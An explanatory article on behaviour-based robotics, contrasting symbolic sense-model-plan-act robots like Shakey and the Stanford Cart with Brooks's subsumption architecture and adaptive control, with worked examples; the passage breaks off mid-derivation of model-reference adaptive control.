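# Behaviour-based AI: situated behaviour, adaptive control and the contrast with symbolic reasoning

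## Symbolic reasoning and robots that sense, model, plan and act

Behaviour-based AI is an approach to building robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The designer builds the controller from modules, each of which does all the processing for one task, from sensor readings to motor commands. One module might keep the robot clear of walls while another follows a corridor. No module holds an overall plan, and competent behaviour comes from the machine's interaction with its surroundings. Researchers in mobile robotics, most prominently Rodney Brooks at MIT, developed the approach from the mid-1980s. Some work also uses adaptive control, in which the controller changes its own parameters during operation in response to measured performance.

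Researchers in behaviour-based AI were reacting against an older design, in which a robot builds a description of its surroundings and reasons from it to a plan. Most of their arguments began as complaints about this design and are hard to understand without knowing how it works.

Some terms from control engineering apply to both. A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as distance or light, into a signal. An actuator, such as a wheel motor, turns a signal into movement or force. The controller is the part, usually a program, that reads the sensors and sets what the actuators do. The state of a system is the set of values that, together with future inputs, determines what happens next. For a wheeled robot, it includes at least position, heading and speed. Feedback means using the sensed results of one action to choose the next. A robot that rolls forward until its bumper touches a wall uses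 a little feedback, while one that rolls forward for three seconds and stops uses none.

### A plan for fetching a box

Symbolic reasoning means deriving conclusions or plans by applying explicit rules to symbols that stand for things in the world. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of technical reports on an early mobile robot, includes an example small enough to follow in full. The robot is in one room, a box is in the next, and the task is to get the box into the robot's room. The program starts from a world model, a stored description of the surroundings, which holds these facts:

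- The robot is in room R1.
- BOX1 is a box, and it is in room R2.
- Door D1 connects R1 to R2, and door D2 connects R2 to R3.
- If a door connects one room to another, it also connects the second to the first.

The computer stores the first fact as the expression INROOM(ROBOT,R1). The expression does not resemble a robot or a room, and it stands for them only as long as the programmers and the sensing routines keep it matched to the building. The last item is a general statement. A rule of inference can use it to derive facts that nobody typed in, such as "D1 connects R2 to R1".

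The program also needs a description of each action the robot can take. Going through a door looks like this:

| GOTHRU(d, r1, r2) | Go through door d from room r1 to room r2 |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The robot is in r1; d connects r1 to r2 |
| Facts to delete | The robot's old location |
| Facts to add | The robot is in r2 |

A second action, PUSHTHRU, has the same form, except that the box must start in the same room as the robot and both change rooms.

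The planner, STRIPS, works backwards. It first tries to prove the goal, "some box is in R1", from the facts in the model, and the proof fails. It then searches for an action whose effects would supply the missing fact, and pushing BOX1 through some door into R1 would do so. The preconditions of the push become the new goal: the robot and BOX1 must be in one room, with a door from there to R1. BOX1 is in R2 and D1 leads back to R1, so the only thing missing is the robot's presence in R2. Going through D1 supplies that, and its preconditions already hold. The finished plan has two steps:

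1. GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
2. PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)

So far, STRIPS has moved nothing in the real building. It has only applied the lists of additions and deletions to its model, producing a series of hypothetical worlds, the last of which contains the goal. Using the plan in the real building requires assuming that each action changes only what its lists mention, and that nobody else changes anything that matters. If a colleague locks D1 or carries the box away while the program is computing, the plan fails even though every step of the proof is still valid.

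This kind of planning fitted a much larger claim about intelligence, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon (1976) stated in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." A physical symbol system is a machine, made of any material, that holds structures built from symbols and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those structures. "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any physical symbol system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. Newell and Simon offered this as an empirical hypothesis that evidence could overturn. It doesn't mention robots or world models, so a robot that plans badly would not refute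 it. But it gave people a reason to think that reasoning was the essential part and that work on cameras and motors could come later.

### Shakey

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) gave the name sense-model-plan-act to the way early mobile robots worked. Modelling software turned signals from cameras and other sensors into a world model, or into corrections to an existing one. A planner then searched for a sequence of actions using the model alone, and lower-level routines converted each action into motor commands. Then the cycle repeated. Brooks emphasised the planning step, during which the program could ignore the actual world.

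The best-known case is Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. The box example comes from its planner, STRIPS. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive whiskers, connected by radio to a mainframe computer. An operator typed in a task, such as blocking a particular door with a particular box. The world model listed doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot itself, with positions in feet and angles in degrees. STRIPS produced a plan, and the robot carried it out using prewritten routines for going to a place or pushing an object.

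The team designed the robot's rooms as well as its software. They gave it boxes and wedges with flat faces painted red, grey or white. Black would have given better contrast, but the range-finder needed reflected light, and red looked dark to the camera while still reflecting enough. Evenly spaced ceiling lights and pale walls nearly eliminated shadows. The team chose floor tiles without visible markings and put a dark moulding along the foot of the walls so that a simple program could find where the wall met the floor. Nilsson reports that a routine for checking whether the path ahead was clear still raised false alarms, because it picked up the texture of the tiles at steep camera angles.

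Shakey was slow. Moravec (1998) writes in *Shakey the robot* that on a very good day it could form and carry out a plan for moving about and pushing blocks "over a period of hours". Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) say in *Shakey*, a retrospective partly by members of the original team, that the robot probably travelled less than a kilometre in its whole working life.

Shakey did, however, check for errors and adjust as it carried out a plan. The model stored an estimate of the error in the robot's position, which grew with every movement. When the estimate passed a limit, the robot took a picture of a doorway or corner and used it to correct its recorded position. A supervising program, PLANEX, checked after each action whether the rest of the plan still applied. Nilsson describes a planned experiment in which the staff would put a box that was not in the model in front of a door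 on the robot's route. The vision routine would detect the box and add it to the model, and PLANEX would find a route through another room without calling the planner again. Kuipers and colleagues regard this recovery from errors as a critical part of the software.

So the design could cope with occasional change. Brooks notes that in some experiments a person secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and the robot never perceived the move itself. It detected the change later, if the change mattered to what it was doing.

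### The Stanford Cart

The Cart, a camera platform on wheels at Stanford's AI laboratory, had a simpler task: to cross a cluttered space to a given point without hitting anything. It had no symbolic planner like STRIPS, and its world model was geometric, a cloud of points in three dimensions, but it followed the same cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes this cycle in enough detail to show how the time was spent.

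At each stop the camera slid along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. One routine picked out 30 or so distinctive patches in the middle picture, and another searched for the same patches in the other eight. The shift of a patch from picture to picture gave its distance, since near things shift more than far ones. The program compared these positions with those from the previous stop to work out how far the Cart had actually moved, because the motors were accurate only to about 20 per cent. It then treated each patch as an obstacle and computed a short path around all of them with a wide margin. The Cart drove about three-quarters of a metre along that path and stopped to take nine more pictures.

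Each such move took ten to fifteen minutes, for an effective speed of 3 to 5 metres an hour. A course of 20 metres with a few obstacles took about five hours. Moravec reports that roughly a third of the fifteen minutes went on getting the pictures into the computer, a third on finding and matching patches, and a third on maintaining the model, planning the path and drawing diagrams of the result. This agrees with Brooks's observation that the early robots spent much of their time on perception and modelling and relatively little on planning and acting. But some of the delay came from poor digitising equipment, which spoiled so many images that the program took 30 raw ones to make each usable picture.

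The two long indoor runs were nearly perfect, in Moravec's judgement, although a failing battery and a busy computer ended the second before the Cart had passed the last gap. The outdoor run went worse because the program kept underestimating how far the Cart had moved. Obstacles detected early and then again later entered the model twice, in different places, until the model showed an open path as blocked. Moravec restarted the program to clear the model, and the Cart, by then four metres from a large cardboard icosahedron, drove into it.

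### When the surroundings move

Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (October 2000) describes two ways that sense-model-plan-act robots fail when their sensor readings change quickly. In one, the modelling software keeps revising the model, each revision invalidates the plan, and the robot stands still, replanning endlessly. In the other, the robot completes a plan and carries it out, assuming that the model still holds. Because the model is out of date, the robot eventually hits something the plan did not allow for.

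Both faults depend on the time, T, between taking the readings and finishing the plan. If something relevant to the plan changes more often than once every T, a controller that checks its model against fresh readings before it moves will always find a mismatch and start again. A controller that skips the check will move, but it will use a description already T old, and an object travelling at speed v may be a distance v × T from its position in the model. With the Cart's ten minutes, a person walking at one metre a second could be 600 metres away from that position. If T were a tenth of a second, the error would be at most ten centimetres, which an ordinary safety margin can absorb.

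Faster computers therefore help a great deal. Harper says that a robot with the processors of 2000 would undoubtedly have done far better at the old tasks. Whether planning is in principle too slow on any computer is a separate dispute.

The robot that replans endlessly looks more like a sound inference from the timing than a well-documented event. Harper, who draws on Brooks for the history, describes robots that almost completely failed outdoors, either staying still or blundering into things. But Brooks writes that nobody ever extended these early systems to actively changing surroundings.

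The Cart's outdoor run is better evidence that a stored model can go out of date. The sun shifted the shadows by up to half a metre between stops, nearly as far as the Cart itself moved, and the sharp edges of shadows were the kind of patch the program tended to track. But the collision had another cause. Moravec found that the program had correctly measured a few points on the icosahedron, then discarded them in a later step that removed doubtful matches. A modest change to that step removed almost all the errors in position when he reran the program on the outdoor pictures. The run shows how fragile a stored model can be, but it is weak evidence that the whole design was hopeless.

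Harper also discusses a more recent case involving a shadow. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, was riding in a demonstration car for an automated highway when it suddenly turned left on a straight road and the safety driver had to seize the wheel. The driver said a shadow about four inches wide had confused the vision system. Harper suggests that the car may have been too slow to update its world model, but more or less admits that this is a guess, having had no description of the car's software. A shadow can mislead a camera-based controller whether or not it keeps a world model.

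### A safety engineer's view, and the words "classic" and "modern"

Harper wrote the paper in reply to an e-mail debate among safety engineers about whether anyone could give adequate assurance for intelligent systems. Three terms were central to that debate. Verification means showing that a system satisfies a stated property or specification. Validation means showing that the specified behaviour is what is needed in real use. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm, whether or not any component has failed.

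The box example shows the difference between verification and validation. An engineer could verify STRIPS by proving that every plan it outputs reaches the goal according to the model. To validate it, the engineer would have to check whether the action descriptions fit real doors and boxes, and whether pushing a box through a doorway is acceptable in a building with people in it. If someone is kneeling behind D1, pushing the box through is hazardous even if the program is correct and the motors work perfectly. Harper complained that formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving software correct, deal only with verification. They take the required behaviour as given, but for an intelligent machine, deciding what behaviour is required is the difficult part.

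Harper divided the field in two to find a theory of that behaviour. "Classic" AI was symbolic reasoning through logical inference. It was the basis of sense-model-plan-act robots and of expert systems, which are programs that give advice from a store of rules. Its researchers treated the links from sensors to symbols and from plans to motors as implementation details. Harper still thought it acceptable for advisory work such as medical diagnosis. "Modern" AI was "task-based situated behaviour via adaptive control", where "situated" means acting through ongoing sensing, so that the effect of a response depends on the environment. Harper preferred it for machines that move among people and objects, and listed behaviour-based AI among its other names.

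Harper used "modern AI" in the sense common at the time, to mean a line of robotics research then about fifteen years old. That research had started from the suspicion that a robot might do better without a complete world model. In 2026 most readers would take the term to mean large neural networks trained on huge collections of text and images.

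## Situated behaviour and layered control

A robot can avoid acting on an out-of-date description of a room by looking at the room again. Brooks made this a principle, "The world is its own best model", and built robots that read their sensors continually and stored very little about their surroundings. They acted sooner after sensing than the Stanford Cart, which had taken ten minutes or more, because they skipped most of the processing it did in between.

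### Situated, embodied, reactive, emergent

A situated machine acts through ongoing sensing. An embodied machine has a physical body, whose movements change what its sensors pick up next. A machine can be either without the other. A robot that rolls forward for three seconds and stops is embodied, but it isn't situated because ongoing sensing doesn't guide its movement. Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game, is situated because it responds continually to events in the game, though it has no body.

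Brooks wanted robots to be both situated and embodied. His practical reason for insisting on a body was that a programmer who writes a simulation also chooses what the simulated sensors return, and can leave out difficulties without noticing. He argues that a physical robot prevents this sort of cheating, but partly withdraws the claim in a footnote, where he concedes that people can also simplify a physical test room and that it may be hard to tell when they have.

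Roboticists call the one-task modules of a behaviour-based controller behaviour modules, or just behaviours. Students of animal behaviour use the word for what an observer sees an animal do, and Brooks regretted the clash. A behaviour-based controller may keep internal state, such as a heading chosen five seconds ago, a running total of wheel turns or even a map. In a purely reactive controller, the command depends only on the current sensor readings, so identical readings always produce identical commands. Brooks writes that his systems "can certainly have state", but some of his group's best-known robots kept hardly any, so people understandably often confuse the two kinds of control.

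Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole machine in its environment that no single module specifies. Brooks quotes Luc Steels's definition, under which a function is emergent if a machine achieves it "indirectly by the interaction of more primitive components among themselves and with the world". Emergent behaviour can be planned. A designer can choose modules because together they will make a robot walk, and the walking is still emergent if none of them contains an instruction to walk. Unplanned behaviour is not always emergent, as when a wheel falls off. Engineers worry about behaviour that is both unplanned and emergent. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks concedes that there is "no a priori guarantee" that useful global behaviour will emerge from smaller units, and compares the designer's position to that of a programmer who relies on rules of thumb to keep a search short.

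### Dividing a controller by task

The sense-model-plan-act design divides a controller by processing stage. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) recalls that this kind of division was the dominant view when Brooks started. The robot can do nothing until the designer has built at least a rough version of every stage. If a later change to one stage alters the form of its outputs, the neighbouring stages must change too.

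Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the controller by task instead. He listed eight levels of competence for a robot, numbered from 0:

- Level 0: avoid contact with objects, moving or still.
- Level 1: wander about without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by heading for distant places that look reachable.
- Levels 3 to 7: build maps and plan routes, notice changes, reason about identifiable objects, carry out plans that change the world, and reason about how objects behave.

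The designer builds a complete controller for level 0, from sensors to motors, debugs it thoroughly and then leaves it unchanged. The designer then adds a second layer of modules, which works with the first to bring the robot to level 1, and so on for higher levels. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture, because each new layer uses the behaviour of the layers below and overrides it where necessary. His original plan allowed for maps and planning at the upper levels. The 1986 robot had levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

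One advantage of layered control is that the robot works as soon as the first layer is finished. Brooks also claimed that the design copes well with failure, because the lower layers carry on if a higher layer is too slow to produce a result. This holds when a higher layer stops sending messages, but not when it keeps sending wrong ones, because the lower layers cannot distinguish a bad override from a good one.

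Freezing the lower layers also has a drawback. A higher layer often taps the wires inside a lower one, so improving the lower layer later can disrupt everything built on it. Layered control still has the kind of interfaces that Brooks criticised in the older design, although there are fewer of them and they carry less information.

### How the modules and wires work

The building block is an augmented finite-state machine. An ordinary finite-state machine is always in one of a few states and moves to another when an event occurs, like a turnstile that is locked until someone inserts a coin. Brooks added registers, which hold values, and timers, which can trigger a change of state when they run out. The machines run side by side, with no shared memory and no central program to call them in turn.

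The Avoid module, for example, has two inputs: the robot's intended heading and a force that represents nearby obstacles.

1. It waits until both a force and a heading have arrived.
2. It adds them to get a direction of travel.
3. It checks whether the result is large enough to matter. If the movement would take less than a second, it goes back to waiting.
4. Otherwise it converts the direction into a motor command, sends it, and goes back to waiting.

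Modules communicate by sending small messages along one-way wires. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new one overwrites the old even if the module hasn't read it. Receivers do not acknowledge messages. Brooks writes that a module might well send ten messages for every one that the receiver examines. Losing messages this way would be unacceptable in a payroll program, but an old distance reading is of little use once a newer one exists.

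A layer affects the one below it through two kinds of junction. In suppression, a new wire joins the input of an existing module, and a message on that wire replaces the usual messages for a fixed time. In inhibition, the new wire joins an output and blocks messages there without replacing them.

In the 1986 version, a single message from a higher layer could block a lower layer's wire for a long preset period. By the time of *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (1989), Brooks had shortened this period to two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each. The higher layer now had to keep sending messages to stay in control, and if it stopped, the layer below regained control of the wire within about 0.08 seconds.

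### Which layer has priority

Accounts of the architecture differ on which layer wins a conflict. *Brooks - behaviour languages* (1994), a page from an online survey of software agents, gives precedence to the lower layers, which handle primitive tasks such as avoiding obstacles. Brooks's own papers give precedence to the higher layers. His 1986 abstract states that higher layers subsume lower ones "by suppressing their outputs". In the wiring he describes, the level 1 module Avoid suppresses the command that a level 0 module sends to the motors.

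The mistake is natural because Level 0 also contains a reflex that stops the robot when something is directly ahead. No higher layer has a wire that blocks this reflex, so in practice it overrides any command from the upper layers. But this is because Brooks put no junction on that wire, and another designer could have added one. In the 1989 robot, he also introduced a third type of junction, called defaulting, which works like suppression except that the original wire takes priority over the new one. Priority in a subsumption controller is therefore set separately at each junction. The higher layer usually wins, but whether a particular robot will stop for an obstacle depends on its wiring.

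### Allen

Allen was the first robot to run on this design. It stood about 30 inches high and 17 inches across, with a ring of twelve sonar range sensors, and a separate computer connected by radio did most of its processing. In the first version of the paper, a memo with the same title, Brooks (1985) showed the controller driving only a simulated robot, and he added the physical robot in the 1986 version.

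Level 0 used six modules. One turned the sonar readings into a rough map of obstacles around the robot, one sent a halt signal if something lay dead ahead, and two drove the motors. The other two produced an urge to move away from things. They treated each obstacle as pushing the robot with a force that falls with the square of distance, so an object at half the distance pushes four times as hard. For obstacles at distances d₁, d₂ and so on, in directions given by the unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, the total push is

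F = −k(u₁/d₁² + u₂/d₂² + …)

where k sets the strength. If F was large enough, the robot moved in that direction. Level 1 added two modules. Wander picked a new heading every ten seconds or so, and Avoid added this heading to F. Level 2 added six more, which looked for a distant open space, set it as a goal and kept track of how far the robot had moved towards it.

With level 0 alone, Allen found an empty space and stayed there until someone approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With level 1 added, it wandered. With level 2 added, it headed for the far side of the room, and if people walked in front of it, it went around them and still reached its goal. Brooks had intended cameras to find the open spaces, but that module was unfinished, so Allen used sonar instead.

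The evidence is that Allen, running level 0, wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without a collision. Brooks adds that the moving obstacles "have, however, been careful to move slowly". He doesn't report the number of runs, the robot's speed or the number of failures. He later wrote that Allen did better than the Cart at comparable tasks, with much less computation. That may well be right, given how slow the Cart was, but the two were not tested on the same course.

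Brooks described one failure, in which a faulty sonar reading sometimes led level 2 to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. Allen drove towards the goal until the goal's pull and the wall's push nearly cancelled. The sum fell below Avoid's threshold, Avoid sent nothing, and the robot sat still. Every module was working as designed, and none contained an instruction to stop there. Another level 2 module started a new search whenever the robot had been idle for a few seconds, and this freed it.

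### Genghis

Genghis was a six-legged walking robot that was 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. Its final controller had 57 augmented finite-state machines running on four small processors, with about a kilobyte of working memory. Forty-eight of the machines were six copies of the same set of eight, one copy for each leg.

Each leg had one motor to swing it back and forth and another to lift it. The way these produce walking is the clearest case of emergence in Brooks's papers:

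1. A single machine for the whole robot sends out signals to lift particular legs in a repeating pattern.
2. When a leg is up, a reflex local to that leg swings it forward.
3. Another reflex puts the leg down again.
4. Meanwhile a second machine for the whole robot adds up how far forward all six legs are. If the sum is positive, it tells all the legs to swing back a little.
5. The raised leg ignores this message. The legs on the ground push backwards, and the body moves forward.

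Brooks needed only 32 machines to achieve walking, and none of them has the job of moving the body forward. The forward motion is emergent, and Brooks presents the result as walking with very limited central coordination. But the rhythm of the legs is not emergent, because one machine sets it. Brooks could replace that machine to switch from lifting three legs at once to lifting them one by one.

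Further layers dealt with rough ground. One set of machines made a leg give way if the force on it rose too high, as when the foot came down on an obstacle. This generally worked, but when the robot tilted steeply, its lower legs carried more weight and gave way, so it tilted further. This effect is not obvious from the rule for a single leg. Brooks fixed the problem by adding two machines that blocked the reflex when the tilt was large.

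He measured the improvement, which makes Genghis unusual among these robots. The test was a single obstacle 5 centimetres high on a flat surface, and the measure was the standard deviation of the tilt sensors' readings over 12 seconds:

| Controller | Pitch (front to back) | Roll (side to side) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking without feedback | 3.592 | 0.624 |
| With legs that give way | 2.325 | 0.451 |
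| With the correction for steep tilt | 1.921 | 0.458 |

The variation in pitch fell by almost half, a real gain on one obstacle. However, Brooks does not report how many times he ran the test, and he gives no figures for falls, for higher obstacles or for the finished robot's most striking ability, following a slowly walking person by their body heat.

### Herbert and the colony architecture

Herbert was a robot built to wander round offices, find an empty drinks can, pick it up and bring it back to where the robot had started. Jonathan Connell programmed Herbert and described the design in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989). The controller had more than 40 behaviour modules spread over 24 processors, and 15 of the modules drove the arm.

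Connell changed the subsumption design in two connected ways. Modules in Allen's upper layers read messages from inside the lower layers, but Herbert's modules sent no messages to one another. Each took its input from sensors and sent its output to a fixed arbitration network. When several modules issued commands, this network determined which one reached the motors.

The second change follows from the first, because a module that receives no messages needs another way to determine when to act. Each module therefore had a test of whether it applied, as well as a rule for computing a command. While the test failed, the module issued no command and left the actuator to the next module in priority. A designer can then place a specialised module above a general one, and the general module will still run the robot except in the few situations the specialised one was built for.

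The modules still had to work in the right order, and Connell used the surroundings to signal when each should act. The module that found cans steered the robot until its arm was lined up with one, but it sent no message to the arm. Instead, the arm modules monitored the wheels, and the arm began to search when the wheels stopped turning. When its sensors located a can, the arm moved the hand until the can was between the fingers. The can then broke an infrared beam, which triggered a separate reflex that closed the hand.

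Even on the return journey, Herbert followed simple rules such as "when going south through a door, turn left", and the distance between its fingers determined which set of rules it used. In effect, the can in its hand served as the record that it had found one. Apart from this, the robot kept no information for longer than three seconds, which puts it close to the purely reactive end of the range.

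This made Herbert flexible. If someone put a can into its hand, the hand closed and the arm drew back as if the robot had found the can itself. But it would also cause mistakes, because the robot did not check what had triggered each behaviour. The grasp reflex responded to anything that broke the beam, including a finger, and the arm would start moving even if the robot had stopped for a reason unrelated to a can.

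Brooks reports that Herbert found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up more than 100 times and navigated for many hours, but performed the entire task, from setting out to returning with a can, only once. He attributes this to the hardware, because the chips worked loose in their sockets after no more than 15 minutes on average. The explanation is plausible, but the reliability of the complete task remains unknown. He also doesn't report how many attempts to pick up a can failed, so the success rate for that step is unknown too.

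### A worked example in a corridor

A small invented robot makes it easier to see how such modules share control. It is about 20 centimetres across and stands in a corridor 100 centimetres wide. Two range sensors point 30 degrees to the left and right of straight ahead, and a third points directly to the right. They measure from the robot's centre, up to 200 centimetres. There is also a compass. The robot has three modules, from lowest to highest:

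- **Avoid** acts if either front reading is below 40. It turns the robot 40 degrees on the spot, away from the shorter reading.
- **Wander** acts if both front readings are at least 40. It turns the robot by a random angle of up to 30 degrees and moves it forward 20 centimetres.
- **Follow-wall** acts if both front readings are at least 40 and the right reading is below 60. It turns the robot to face along the corridor, in whichever direction is nearer to its present heading, and moves it forward 20 centimetres.

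The highest module that produces an output controls the robot. The robot starts slightly left of the middle of the corridor, facing along it. A person steps in front of it at step 4 and is gone by step 5.

| Step | Front left | Front right | Right | Avoid | Wander | Follow-wall | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 124 | 62 | silent | 20° right, forward | silent | Wander |
| 2 | 200+ | 72 | 59 | silent | 30° left, forward | face along corridor, forward | Follow-wall |
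| 3 | 90 | 110 | 55 | silent | 10° right, forward | straight on | Follow-wall |
| 4 | 90 | 36 | 55 | 40° left | silent | silent | Avoid |
| 5 | 48 | 200+ | 72 | silent | 30° right, forward | silent | Wander |

At step 1 the wall is too far away for follow-wall to act, and a random turn brings the robot within range. At step 2 both upper modules issue a command, and follow-wall takes precedence because it is the higher of the two.

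Step 4 works only because follow-wall issues no command. The right-hand wall is still only 55 centimetres away, so without the condition on the front readings, follow-wall would have commanded "straight on". As the highest module, it would have overridden avoid and driven the robot at the person. When higher layers have priority, the robot's safety depends on the upper modules' tests for when to issue no command.

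After the turn, the right sensor points at the wall at an angle and its reading rises to 72. Follow-wall therefore becomes inactive at step 5, although the wall has not moved. The module receives only a number that a wall usually produces. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks (1990) proposes analysing a robot by defining wall-following as keeping certain sonar readings within certain ranges, and then asking which arrangements of the real world could have produced those readings.

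Now suppose that two boards close off the corridor ahead. They meet at a right angle in the middle of the corridor, with the corner pointing away from the robot. The robot follows the same rules as before and approaches 48 centimetres from the right-hand wall.

| Step | Front left | Front right | Right | Winner | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 43 | 48 | Follow-wall | straight on |
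| 2 | 31 | 28 | 38 | Avoid | 40° left |
| 3 | 33 | 36 | 27 | Avoid | 40° right |
| 4 | 31 | 28 | 38 | Avoid | 40° left |
| 5 | 33 | 36 | 27 | Avoid | 40° right |

At step 2 the right-hand board is nearer, so avoid turns the robot left. The robot then faces the left-hand board, so avoid turns it right, back to its earlier heading. Steps 2 and 3 repeat as long as the turns are exact. Wander might break the pattern with a random move, but it does nothing whenever something is close in front. A module like the one that rescued Allen would not help either, because that module acted when the robot was idle, and this robot keeps turning.

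Small errors in the robot's turns would probably free it. If they add up until the robot faces a little over 5 degrees further left at step 3, the front-right reading becomes the shorter one. Avoid then keeps turning the robot left until it faces away from the boards, and follow-wall takes it back down the corridor. More accurate motors might reduce these errors enough to leave the robot trapped permanently.

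It would be hard to predict any of this from the three rules alone. The same rules that get the robot round a person keep it stuck between the boards, and only the corridor is different. The designer could fix this particular trap with a little internal state, by adding a module that counts reversals and turns the robot around after, say, six of them, but the next odd corner might need another module.

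### Adding commands together, and spreading activation

Fixed priority is one form of arbitration among several. Ronald Arkin, another pioneer of behaviour-based robotics, had each module output an arrow whose direction and length represent the movement it calls for. The controller multiplies each arrow by a weight and adds them all up:

V = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + g₃v₃ + …

The robot then moves along V, and no single behaviour has full control. At step 4 in the corridor, a forward arrow from follow-wall and a leftward arrow from avoid would together steer the robot in a smooth curve round the person, whereas the robot with fixed priority stops and swivels.

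The drawback of adding arrows is that they can cancel. Between the two boards, the push back from the boards would at some point balance the pull along the corridor, and the robot would stand still. Arkin added a small random arrow to get the robot moving again, an effect the bad motors had produced by accident. Adding can also turn two good commands into a bad one. If one module steers left of a post and another steers right of it, the sum points at the post, whereas fixed priority would select one side.

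In practice, fixed priority and vector addition overlap. Allen, the original subsumption robot, added forces and headings inside its Avoid module, then used suppression to replace the lower layer's motor command with the sum. It stalled in front of a wall, which is the standard failure of adding vectors, even though textbooks would class it as a fixed-priority robot.

Pattie Maes, who worked with Brooks at MIT, designed a different scheme. Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can run and a list of the changes it is likely to bring about, much like the action descriptions in the planner STRIPS. Each module also has a number called its activation. A module receives activation from the current situation if its conditions hold, and from the robot's goals if its effects would help to achieve them. A module that cannot run yet passes some activation to modules whose effects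 would make it possible, and modules reduce the activation of others that would undo their conditions. At each moment the controller runs the module with the highest activation, provided that its conditions hold and its activation has passed a threshold. If no module qualifies, the controller lowers the threshold and tries again.

The result can resemble planning, since activation flows backwards from a goal through the steps that lead to it, but the controller has no explicit plan. Changing the goal changes which module runs without any rewiring, which fixed priority does not allow, but the robot's behaviour is harder to predict. With fixed priority, an engineer can work out which module will win from the current outputs and the wiring. Here the winner also depends on how activation has built up over time and on several parameters that the designer has to tune. Brooks later adopted part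 of the idea so that whole groups of modules could switch on and off.

Brooks found that the interactions between layers grew more complex as the layers multiplied. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* lists combining "more than a dozen" modules into a productive whole among the problems to solve soon. At the time, the robot Herbert was already running more than 40.

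## Adaptive control and neurocontrol

Allen and Herbert's rules did not change after the robots were built. Such robots depend on their bodies and surroundings staying roughly as they were during testing. If a motor weakens or the floor becomes slippery, the same command produces less movement, and a rule may stop working. Harper acknowledged that this looks like a weakness of situated behaviour, but answered that animals and people can change how they respond to a stimulus until the behaviour works again. Adaptive control applies the same idea in engineering.

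### Four meanings of "adaptive"

Engineers use the word "adaptive" for at least four kinds of machine. A delivery robot may have to hold a steady speed while carrying loads of different weights.

In ordinary feedback control, the simplest controller multiplies the difference between the target speed and the measured speed by a fixed number, called a gain, and sends the result to the motor. When a heavy load slows the robot, the difference grows and the motor gets more power, but the rule stays the same.

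Another option is a neural network, a program that computes its outputs from its inputs using many adjustable numbers called weights. The designer trains the network on many different loads and then freezes the weights. Recent commands and speeds still update the network's internal state, so it soon issues different commands for a heavy load than for a light one. Rapid motor adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, worked this way on a four-legged robot. One network used about half a second of recent movement to estimate the effects of conditions such as payload and ground friction, and a second network used the estimate to control the legs. Both kept the weights they had learned in simulation.

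An adaptive controller changes its gains or weights while the robot is working, in response to measured error. Neural-Fly, a drone controller from Caltech (2022), used a neural network trained beforehand on about 12 minutes of flight data. In flight, it adjusted only the network's last set of coefficients to suit the wind at that moment.

Engineers can collect data from robots in service, retrain the controller and install the new version. The controller stays fixed between releases, so they can test each version before anyone uses it.

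Only the third case is adaptive control in the strict sense. Neurocontrol (control by a neural network) also counts as adaptive in the second case, if the internal state actually tracks changing conditions. The boundary between these two cases is partly a matter of convention, since one can always treat a changing gain as part of the internal state. For a particular machine, it is more useful to ask which numbers can change, by what rule and how far.

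Randall Beer's artificial insect shows why the distinctions matter, because it is neural and situated but has fixed weights. Harper describes a simulation in which neuron-like elements produced walking and feeding in direct response to the insect's simulated senses. They could excite or inhibit one another, which settled conflicts between behaviours. Links between the leg circuits produced the tripod gait of real insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing. *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control* (Harper and Winfield, 2006) includes a diagram of the circuit for one leg, which has a pacemaker neuron, sensors for the leg's forward and backward angles, and three motor neurons labelled stance, foot and swing. Beer later demonstrated a six-legged robot based on the simulation.

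The activity of these neurons changes constantly as the insect walks. But Beer chose the connections between them in advance, and no part of the network measures how well the insect is walking and adjusts them accordingly, so this is not adaptive control. If one leg became weak, the insect would respond only as far as its sensors and existing connections allowed, though that might be enough to keep it walking.

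This exposes a problem with Harper's name for the whole approach, "task-based situated behaviour via adaptive control". The two machines he singles out as particularly interesting, Beer's insect and Herbert, do not change their own parameters. By 2006 Harper and Winfield had deliberately left learning out of their design method because they thought it would be hard to argue that modules produced by generalising from examples were safe. Situated behaviour therefore does not require adaptive control, which can also be used in aircraft autopilots that have no behaviour modules.

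### Following a reference model

Model-reference adaptive control is a standard form of the third case and is simple enough to derive in full. The designer writes a reference model of how the machine should respond to commands. A computer runs this model alongside the real machine and adjusts the controller's gains to reduce the difference between their responses. The model describes only the desired response, not the machine's surroundings.

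Take a machine with one quantity to control, x. It could be the rate at which an aircraft's nose is pitching up, with u the deflection of the tail surfaces and r the rate the pilot asks for. Write x′ for the rate of change of x. The machine obeys

x′ = ax + bu

where a describes how x changes when left alone and b, which is positive, is the strength of the controls. The designer knows that b is positive but does not know the value of a or b. The reference model is

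xₘ′ = −aₘxₘ + aₘr

This moves xₘ smoothly towards r, and a larger aₘ makes it move faster. The controller adds two terms, each with its own gain:

u = kₓx + kᵣr

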